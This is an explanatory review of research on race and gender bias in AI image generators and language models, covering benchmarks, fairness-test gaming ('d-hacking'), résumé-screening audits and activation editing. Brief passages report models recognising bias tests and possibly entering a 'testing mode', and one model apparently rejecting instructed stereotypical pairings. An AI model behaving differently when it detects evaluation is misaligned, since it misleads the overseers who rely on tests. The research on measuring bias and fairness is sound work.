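On one reading of the Gemini affair, Google's correction was too crude, and a model that understood context would vary the race and gender of the doctors but not of the soldiers. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Beyond Overcorrection*, generating 100 images for each of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts left race and gender open ("farmer"), and 40 fixed one of them ("pope", "samurai"). Most image models seldom drew the wrong race or gender for the fixed prompts but drew too narrow a range of people for the open ones. Adobe's Firefly drew a wider range but made more mistakes on the fixed prompts.

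The researchers then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering it at random towards men or women, or towards different races, widened the range of people shown but also altered the popes. The best method used a language model, Llama 3, to identify which traits a prompt left open and rewrite the prompt before it reached the image generator. This widened the range without the errors. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that two older diversity prompts cut accuracy on historical figures by 11.03% on average, and it similarly proposes giving the generator relevant historical facts. Gemini's images of soldiers from 1943 therefore look like an avoidable mistake.

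Greater capability does not seem to be enough, however. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with more general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four normative sets with ten models, some much newer. Asking a model to reconsider its answer lowered DiffAware in 33 of 40 combinations of model and question set. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the score on questions about affirmative action fell from 77% to 25%. One of the three follow-up prompts they averaged merely repeated the question, so the anti-bias wording may not account for all of the decline.

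Zhang and colleagues had the model first decide whether group membership mattered in the situation and then answer. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score on the same questions to 90%. But the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was half, and its accuracy over the whole set dropped from 60% to 52%. Accuracy reached 86% when the researchers supplied the correct first step, so the model could act on a relevant difference but could not tell when there was one. It had to answer in a single word, and might have done better with room to reason or access to employment statistics.

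Image models in use in January 2026 can still produce mostly white people from neutral prompts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from phrases such as "a person" and "a human being", using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Face-analysis software classed 96% of the people as white. Google's model drew women 94% of the time, and OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. The software classed none of the 1,600 people from Google's model as Black, but it may have missed some variety, because separate measurements found a wider range of skin tones in Google's pictures than in OpenAI's. Balestri used the models through their programming interfaces, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

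Progress has not been steady either. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown produced 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77% of the people in the first two generations, 81% in the third and 70% in the fourth. At least 82% of the scientists pictured were men in every generation, although women hold 48% of science jobs in the United States. Prompts that ask for balance can still overshoot. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), one such prompt changed Grok-2's pictures of chief executives from no women to all women, though each set had only ten pictures.

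The other reading is that no rule set in advance can settle a contested depiction, however capable the model. "An American woman", one of the requests that started the 2024 dispute, is a better example than the German soldier because no fact determines which few women should stand for the whole group. Even historical requests often lack an agreed answer. *Synthetic History* (2025) could not establish a factual baseline for who took part in everyday activities across the periods and cultures it covered, and used a language model's estimates instead. Friedrich and colleagues had to decide that an "aristocrat" could be of any race or gender and that a "crusader knight" was male, but others might decide differently. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, questions whether there is a right way to generate fake Nazis.

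This second reading is persuasive about such cases, but it applies to fewer cases than its supporters may think. Many requests have a factual answer, which a system can get right by looking it up. For the rest, a company can decide in advance to let the user choose. Wang and colleagues point to translation software that shows both gendered forms. An image generator could show several different women and ask which one the user had in mind. Many people will take the first picture anyway, so the company still has to choose which picture to show first.

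## Bias tests on a model and tests of the task it performs

Sergey Brin blamed the Gemini episode mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Developers do test their models for bias, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A good score may reassure buyers and regulators, but it helps the people affected only if models that score well also do less harm in use.

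### How a bias benchmark works

WinoBias, a benchmark about gender and occupation, contains 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. The right answer is the physician, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". An early version of *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) scores each item by the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer with each pronoun. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 0.9 for "physician" after "he" and 0.6 after "she" would give the item a score of 0.3. The model's bias score is the average over all the items, and zero means that the stereotype made no difference on average.

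Many questions in another benchmark, BBQ, come with a short passage that doesn't contain the answer. For example, the model might be asked whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, and it loses marks for guessing. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ. The benchmark can hardly separate the best models any longer.

A model's bias test scores can predict harm only if the model behaves in its real task much as it does on the test. The test items must cover the groups and languages of the people affected, and the behaviour they measure must affect those people. A model that mishandles pronouns could garble a summary of a female doctor's notes, but that error has no obvious connection with who gets a loan. The rest of the product, such as its instructions and settings, must also not change the model's behaviour much.

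The form of the test can also affect the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that gender-bias scores are brittle, and ask whether controlled questions put a model into a "testing mode" absent in ordinary use. They also found that forcing a model to choose tends to show more bias than reading its probabilities. This makes sense because a model that gives "he" a probability of 55% leans only slightly towards men, but picks "he" every time if it must name the more likely word.

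### Systems that pass a test and still discriminate

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs four cases in which a system that treats groups differently would pass a reasonable-looking test. The paper uses mostly small models that are now old, so the cases show that this can happen, not how often.

In one hiring case, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social worker's job, then made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Five small models summarised all 1,000 versions for a hiring manager. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, here written by a much larger model. All five models passed, because their average scores for the four groups differed by no more than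 0.02. Meta's Llama-2-7B had the highest overall score, so an employer might well have chosen it.

Zollo and colleagues then had another model, Llama-3-70B, play the manager. It rated each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and a 9 or 10 meant an interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, Llama-3-70B chose white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the résumés were identical. With summaries by Google's Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was under 2 points. Llama-3-70B's own response to names explains only part of the gap with Llama-2-7B's summaries. When Llama-2-7B summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the gap fell from 5.2 points to 2 (38.4% against 36.4%).

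Two summaries by Alibaba's Qwen-2 suggest how ROUGE can miss the problem. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 and the one for "John Harris" scored 0.33, but Harris's was longer and more positive, and only he got an interview. Gemma-2-2B's summaries differed less between groups than Llama-2-7B's in length, tone and words suggesting empathy or reliability, so Zollo and colleagues recommend such measures, chosen to suit the task. That seems sensible, though with only five models, some measures could match the interview gap by chance.

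Users of Stable Diffusion 3 can change its "guidance scale", which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. Zollo and colleagues asked the model for photos of white, Black, Asian and Latina women, 128 of each, and used a classifier to rate how sexualised they were. At a setting of 3, the four groups had similar ratings. From 7 upwards, the ratings for Latina women were far higher, while those for the other groups hardly changed. A developer who tested only the lower setting would have missed this difference.

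The researchers put 1,000 hostile questions about gay people to two sizes of Gemma-2 and counted the toxic replies. When the questions were asked on their own, the larger model, with 9 billion parameters, gave fewer toxic replies than the one with 2 billion. When the same questions followed one, three or five exchanges about school maths or medicine, the larger model consistently gave more. However, the larger model had written the earlier answers in every conversation, including those the smaller model continued, which may have affected the comparison.

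In the last case, the deployment stays the same and only the test changes. Regulators often recommend red teaming, in which testers attack a system with prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and developers now commonly have a language model write the attacks. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 attacks each, with women as the target, and tried them on four chatbots. Across all the attacks, Llama-3-8B was the most easily provoked into offensive replies. But a developer who had used only Mistral-7B's attacks would have concluded that Llama-3-8B was the safest of the four. The prompts told the chatbots that they could be negative, so the replies are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet such abuse.

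### Discrimination hacking

Zollo and colleagues call this danger "discrimination hacking", or "d-hacking", a term from an earlier paper by Black, Gillis and Hall, two of whom also worked on this one. It means arriving at a fairness test that makes a system look unbiased even though the result doesn't carry over to real use. This can be deliberate, but a team that tries several tests, fixes the faults in the ones that look wrong and publishes the one that looks right may believe it is improving its methods.

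Suppose that four chatbots are equally good and each of seven tests ranks them at random, independently of the others. The chance that a particular chatbot never comes first is (3/4)⁷, or about 13%, so its developer has an 87% chance of finding at least one test on which it wins. Real tests aren't pure noise, but their results vary enough that a developer could choose one that favors its chatbot. Zollo and colleagues advise developers to run a range of attacks and to publish the code, the prompts and the names of the models that wrote the prompts.

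### Two stages that pass and a process that fails

The interview gap in the hiring case might not have triggered a legal warning. If the best-off group's selection rate was near 38%, as in the test without names, a gap of 5.2 points gives an impact ratio of about 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. However, a tool may be only one part of a longer hiring process.

Suppose an employer uses two screening tools in turn, and each passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 42% of those in group B. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But applicants must pass both tools, so the whole process passes 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, of group A and 0.42 × 0.42, or 17.6%, of group B. Its impact ratio is about 0.71, which is below the threshold even though each tool is above it. To keep the whole process at 0.8, each tool would need a ratio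 of about 0.89.

This assumes that the stage-two rates hold among the people who passed stage one, which may not be true. If the first tool was too strict with group B, those who got through may be unusually strong, and the second tool might pass more than 42% of them. It would have to pass at least 47.6% for the ratio across both stages to reach 0.8. It could also pass fewer than 42%, and then the ratio would fall below 0.71. The only way to find out is to follow the same applicants through both stages.

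*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that "fairness does not compose." Neither vendor in the example could discover the problem by testing only its own tool, however honestly, because the problem also depends on the other vendor's tool.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

Constructed cases do not show how well benchmarks work in general. The published version of *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard short test with three longer writing tasks. The short test gives a model an unfinished phrase such as "Nurse is" and measures the probability it assigns to male and female words as the next word. In the writing tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for English learners. The researchers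 used the same 40 occupations throughout and counted the pronouns in the longer texts.

Each test produced three scores. Skew is the average, across occupations, of the male share minus the female share. Neutrality is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign. Stereotype is the average of the stereotypical gender's share minus the other gender's share. If a model makes 90% of carpenters men and 90% of nurses women, its skew is 0 because the two differences cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. If it makes everyone a woman, its stereotype score is 0, the best possible, even though its skew of −1 and neutrality score of 1 are the worst possible.

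Even when they used the same measure, the short test agreed poorly with the realistic ones. Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by each test and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The nine correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Using the short test to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 would have given the right answer on three of the nine realistic scores, as often as guessing, and using it to pick among all seven models would have given the right answer on none.

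With only seven models, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.8 before one can confidently rule out chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Three of the nine correlations were above 0.5. The models are also old, and the comparison covers only one kind of bias. Still, the study shows that nobody had good grounds for assuming the short test could stand in for the longer tasks.

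Replacing the short test with a more realistic one wouldn't solve the problem either. The rankings from the three writing tasks barely agreed, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 (this comparison included two more models). A publisher of bedtime stories therefore couldn't rely on a language school's test. Lum and colleagues say their own tasks have the same limitation, and they advise a teacher worried about gender in examples to test the intended use.

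### Stereotypes in open-ended stories

Researchers have recently run much larger tests of how models fill in details they aren't given. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI-testing company Giskard, asked 23 models to write stories, each based on one fact about a character, such as a religion or an income level, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 in all. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, job, education and other traits.

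The researchers looked for traits that occurred together more often than expected. Their measure, lift, is the share of a group's characters who have a trait divided by the share of all characters who have it. If 15% of Jewish characters worked in finance and 5% of all characters did, the lift would be 3 (again with invented numbers). The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate how harmful the associations were, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

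Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, along with around 200 harmless ones. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better. These patterns appear across many stories, and a reader might find nothing objectionable in any one of them. This helps to explain how models can get near-perfect scores on BBQ and still stereotype, as BBQ tests whether a model declines to guess things like who is good at maths, not whether it can invent a varied cast of characters.

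About half of the harmful associations that a given model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten prompt languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A provider that tests only in English would miss many of these associations. The study probably missed some too, because its raters were all in Britain and about 90% were white. People from the groups concerned may object to things these raters did not, a possibility that a study with South Asian participants explored for AI images.

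Language models could rate the harm instead. Their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but were too lenient about stereotypes involving age, religion, income and immigration, and somewhat too strict about gender. When Le Jeune and colleagues changed the prompt, forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not. Further tests could check what else such a ban suppresses, since Wang and colleagues found that anti-bias instructions made models overlook real differences.

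### Animal stories and the limits of neutrality

A model can also avoid stereotypes by leaving gender out, and this can hide an imbalance. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the setting that controls randomness, and collected 23,800 stories. The models called the animal "it" or just repeated its name in 57.2% of the stories, made it male in 40.6% and made it female in 2.2%. Of the 3,400 stories about each animal, dogs were female in 19 and bears in 8.

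The researchers compared this with stories from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who had completed nearly the same story. The readers made the animal female in 13.4% of cases, which Finkley and colleagues describe as six times the models' rate. But the readers' animals all went to a river, while the models' also went to a farm, a kitchen or a store. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the readers' rate was closer to five times the models' when the setting was the same. Among river animals given a gender, 25% of the readers' and 8% of the models' were female.

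How fair a model looks here depends on whether the neutral stories are counted. Mistral Medium made 27.9% of its animals male and 0.2% female, and this gap of 27.7 points is the second smallest of the six models. Among only the animals given a gender, however, more than 99% were male, the most lopsided result of the six. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 was no improvement on GPT-4o, making 65.2% of its animals male compared with 40.2%.

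Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language to prevent bias, and that this erases female characters. They did not compare models before and after such training. English speakers also often call an animal "it", and the readers avoided gender in nearly half of their own stories. The shortage of female animals is clear whatever the cause, and a test that gives neutral language a perfect score would not detect it.

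### How much reasoning a stereotype saves

All of these tests examine a model's final output. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured how much work reasoning models do before they answer by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their intermediate steps. This count took the place of the reaction times in the Implicit Association Test, in which people typically sort words faster when the pairings match common associations.

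Lee and Lai told a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and then asked it to sort a name such as "Steve". In the other condition they reversed the rule. In their illustration, the model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family". They ran ten such tests, on race, gender, age and other subjects, with 20 wordings of the question, for a total of 12,920 requests per commercial model. In most of the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B used significantly more tokens for the pairings that broke the association. On race and gender, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical pairings. Lee and Lai think its safety training made it flag or reject them.

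An ordinary bias test would probably find nothing here, since the instructions dictate the right answer and a model can give it every time. But the extra work isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice, since it may just take more steps to follow a rule that goes against familiar patterns of language. In two of the ten tests, one on flowers and insects and the other on musical instruments and weapons, the same difference would harm nobody.

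Those steps may even be useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured which words models pair with which group, with reasoning switched off and on. If a model pairs 7 of 8 career words with men and 6 of 8 home words with women, its score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1, or about 0.63, where 0 means no overall preference. Reasoning reduced such scores in some settings. The two studies suggest that a model can process a stereotype more easily and still avoid acting on it if it can reason first. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money should therefore repeat the bias tests.

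### Why test the model at all?

Despite these results, model tests have practical advantages that are hard to replace with tests of real uses. They cost little to run, and a provider can repeat the same items on every new version, which would reveal a change like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in the animal stories. A provider can also run them before release, whereas a test based on real outcomes has to wait until the system has affected real people.

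Bias tests on a model can also catch faults that every deployment inherits. A quarter of the harmful associations in StereoTales appeared in at least half of the models, so a school that disliked one company's stories might not avoid the problem by switching to another company's model. It would be wasteful for each school and publisher to discover the association between Jewish people and finance on its own.

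A failed test is still meaningful despite the weak correlations that Lum and colleagues found, which concern whether a test ranks models correctly for some other task. If a model writes something demeaning in response to a plausible request, the tester has found a real fault without having to predict anything. Lum and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain useful. Lee and Lai cite earlier work in which models' answers on a word-pairing test correlated with biased choices in decision tasks, so some short tests may predict more than others.

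Passing a bias test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass covers only the questions, languages and settings that the tester tried. A deployer still has to test the model on its own task, as researchers do when they give résumé screeners realistic job descriptions and instructions. If the process has several stages, the deployer is often the only party that can test all of it, since no vendor sees every applicant rejected at the other stages.

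## Language models that screen résumés

An employer with several hundred applications for one job can use a language model to choose whom to interview. Long before such models existed, economists ran matched-pair tests on human recruiters, sending fictitious applications under different names and counting the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, after adjustment for employer and occupation. Researchers test a language model by putting it in the recruiter's place.

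### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

In early tests of this kind, models given a short prompt, a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate treated the groups almost equally. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether this would still hold with a prompt more like one an employer would write.

Researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They asked seven models whether to interview each candidate, yes or no. Three were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), and four were open models, which anyone can download and run (Mistral Small 24B and Google's Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B). Newer versions have since replaced most of them.

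Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest said that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. A more emphatic one, from an earlier study, prohibited discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. Another told the model to look for hidden assumptions, such as a requirement the job does not need. The longest had several paragraphs on judging skills and experience, and cautioned against replacing one kind of bias with another.

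With the simple prompt, the average gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was 2 percentage points or less for every model. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap grew to between 6 and 9 points in the commercial models and almost 12 points in Mistral Small, in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured women, usually by less. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Deleting a passage about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

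With the shortest instruction and the Meta text, Mistral Small accepted 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of White candidates, an impact ratio of 0.67. A gap of this size could matter legally. No wording worked in every case. The emphatic instruction held Mistral Small's gap to 4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had an 11-point gap with the same wording.

The simple test may have found so little bias partly because the models accepted so many candidates. Gemma-2 27B accepted about 95%, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75% on the simple prompt and its gap was still about 1 point. With the Meta text, it accepted 59% and the gap was nearly 7 points. An employer who plans to interview few people should still test the model at a similarly low acceptance rate.

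Karvonen and Marks also asked the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4. This removed most of the gap, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by about 4 points. When they added a rule that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview, average gaps of 5 to 8 points appeared. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, a gap of about 6 points that made White candidates half as likely to get an interview.

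### College affiliations and written reasons

Deleting names from résumés would not necessarily help, because an applicant's college can also signal gender or race. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, mention a recruiting tool at Amazon that discriminated against graduates of women's colleges. Karvonen and Marks tested for a similar effect with race by removing the names and adding one line that said the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta text, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by nearly 8 points, and the other two open models did so by 2 to 3 points.

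A college can signal prestige and other things besides race. The best evidence that the models were responding to race is that a correction Karvonen and Marks built using only names also removed most of this gap.

The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked them with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, and found no mention in those explanations either. One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work in the military and a degree in electrical engineering. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude recommended an interview, explaining that the skills were transferable even though all the experience was in government. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the government background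 and the lack of work at a modern technology company. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a human reviewer who saw only one would have little reason to object.

### Editing the model's activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token of the text at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and earlier research had found that models often encode a concept as a direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks aimed to find the directions that correspond to race and gender, then hold every activation at a neutral position along them.

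To find the race direction, the researchers ran the model on short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions, in which the people's race varied. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the White and the Black versions. Call these averages r₁ and r₂. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, σ, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero:

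d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + ε)

The division stops numbers that always vary widely from dominating the result. Scaling d to a length of 1 gives the direction u. The position of any activation along u is its dot product with u, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The neutral position, b, is the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

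When the model later reads a résumé, the software replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose activations had only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 4 and 2 along u, so b is 3. An activation of (5, 1) lies at 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8 along u. The edit subtracts 0.8 times u, which leaves (4.52, 0.36), at 3 along u. It moves every other activation to 3 along u too, whichever group the candidate seems to belong to, and doesn't change the activation's position at right angles to u. The software makes this edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer. A simpler edit that set the position along u to zero worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

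The table shows the race results for the four open models, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of a model's general ability.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt (points) | Gap, Meta text (points) | Gap, Meta text after edit (points) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
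| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | −3.71 |

Across all tests of the edit, Karvonen and Marks report average gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Gaps were larger for some individual instructions. Gemma-3 12B, for example, still favoured women by 5.4 points when instructed to look for hidden assumptions.

The edit can also change how many candidates a model accepts, which the exam scores don't measure. With the Meta text, it raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 54% to 67% and lowered Mistral Small's from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. That cannot explain Gemma-3 12B's result, because its new rate is higher than its old rate for either group (about 48% for White and 59% for Black candidates). Mistral Small ended up accepting both groups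 at close to its old rate for White candidates, so Black candidates lost interviews and White candidates hardly gained any. An employer who adopted the edit would need to check how many people the model accepts as well as whether it accepts both groups equally.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence in this field for a model-level fix. The researchers built the edit from short invented scenarios, yet it worked on real résumés, with text from two companies, under a strict selection rule, and when colleges replaced names. Anti-bias instructions, a system-level fix, had failed under the same conditions. This result is fairly close to a case that would count against the weak claim, where a change to the model closes gaps in several uses without deployers changing anything. But the decisions were simulated, the résumés all came from one occupation, and the prompts mostly lacked a detailed job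 description.

The edit covers only the Black/White and male/female contrasts. Karvonen and Marks did not test it for age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups. To extend the edit, someone would have to choose which attributes to add and collect examples of each.

Editing a model's activations also requires access to its internals. An employer that rents GPT-4o sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, so it cannot alter the activations. Karvonen and Marks could therefore edit only the open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could make a similar edit to their own models, but probably should not leave it on for every customer. Wang and colleagues' work on difference awareness showed that the right answer to many questions depends on group membership, and a model that cannot register gender may get those questions wrong. The provider would have to know that a customer was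 screening résumés, or let the customer switch the edit on. Who must act if neither the provider nor the customer does is partly a legal question, which an American court is considering in Mobley v. Workday.

### An embedding system that favoured White names

A well-known earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models and found bias in the opposite direction. An embedding model turns a whole document into one list of numbers and doesn't generate text. Software can then rank résumés by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each résumé's list matches the job description's list in direction.

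Suppose the job description becomes the list (0.6, 0.8) and a résumé becomes (0.8, 0.6). Both lists have a length of 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.96. If a different name at the top changes the résumé's list to (0.78, 0.626), the similarity rises to about 0.969. A difference this small would not matter to a reader, but it can determine who makes the shortlist when hundreds of résumés have similar scores.

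Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the résumés first names typical of Black or White men or women, always with the surname Williams, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in all 27 tests.

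The 85.1% is a share of tests and does not measure how large the advantage was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) went back to the data to estimate its size in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. For one of the models, GritLM, they selected the top 50 résumés for each job and compared White men with Black men. They calculated an impact ratio by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group it belonged to. The ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in about 55% of the screenings. With only 50 places, however, chance alone can produce a low ratio. If a coin toss gave each place to one of two equally large groups, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The consistent direction of the original tests is therefore better evidence of bias than the 55% figure.

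But the direction depended on how Wilson and Caliskan chose the names. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to 1, so they first picked White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones in a large collection of text. When they used equally frequent names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original choice is arguably more realistic, since real applicants' names differ in frequency. But with those names, the models may have been responding partly to how common a name was.

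The embedding models and the chat models might also differ because of what they do and how they were trained. An embedding model only measures how similar texts are. All three in this audit were built on Mistral-7B, a model trained to predict the next word, and their further training mainly taught them to place matching texts close together. The chat models that Karvonen and Marks tested were trained on feedback from human raters, which may have taught them to avoid disadvantaging Black and female candidates. Some may have overcorrected, as Google's image generator did.

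Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They gave 14 chat models about 24,000 pairs of applicants each, all for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. However, the researchers tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after its later training. Their prompts included the employer's name and location, so those details alone may not produce gaps as large as Mistral Small's.

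An employer could easily use an embedding model to reduce 2,000 applications to 200 and a chat model to choose 20 of those. If the embedding model favoured White men and the chat model favoured Black candidates, the final totals might look balanced. But a Black man rejected by the embedding model would gain nothing from the chat model's preference, and a White man could lose his place because of it. The employer also could not predict either model's bias by auditing the other.

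### Audits from 2026

Newer models often show little bias when the prompt is plain. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked applicants for jobs and loans, and judged the urgency of medical cases. None of the 36 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank at least as much as any measured demographic effect.

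They also found that models can usually identify an obvious bias test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also tied every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties on names don't suggest that they were treating race differently from other details. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications also varied, which the models described as bias tests without being asked only 2% of the time.

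These results do not overturn those of Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts were deliberately minimal and much closer to the simple test than to the one with Meta's careers page. Models may have improved since 2025, but the older models also produced null results on plain prompts.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small open models identical candidate profiles labelled with a gender or race and varied the wording of the job advertisement. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "dominant", with job titles to match, the models recommended women less strongly. Cooperative wording partly reversed this. Advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. The deployer's text again brought out a bias, this time against women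 and minorities. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the prompts stated each candidate's group, so larger models that have to infer the group from names might behave differently.

The answer can also depend on which decision researchers measure. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They had five mostly older models estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent. The versions also contained gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller experiment separated these descriptions from the name, title and pronouns.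 Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A model could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest paying them less.

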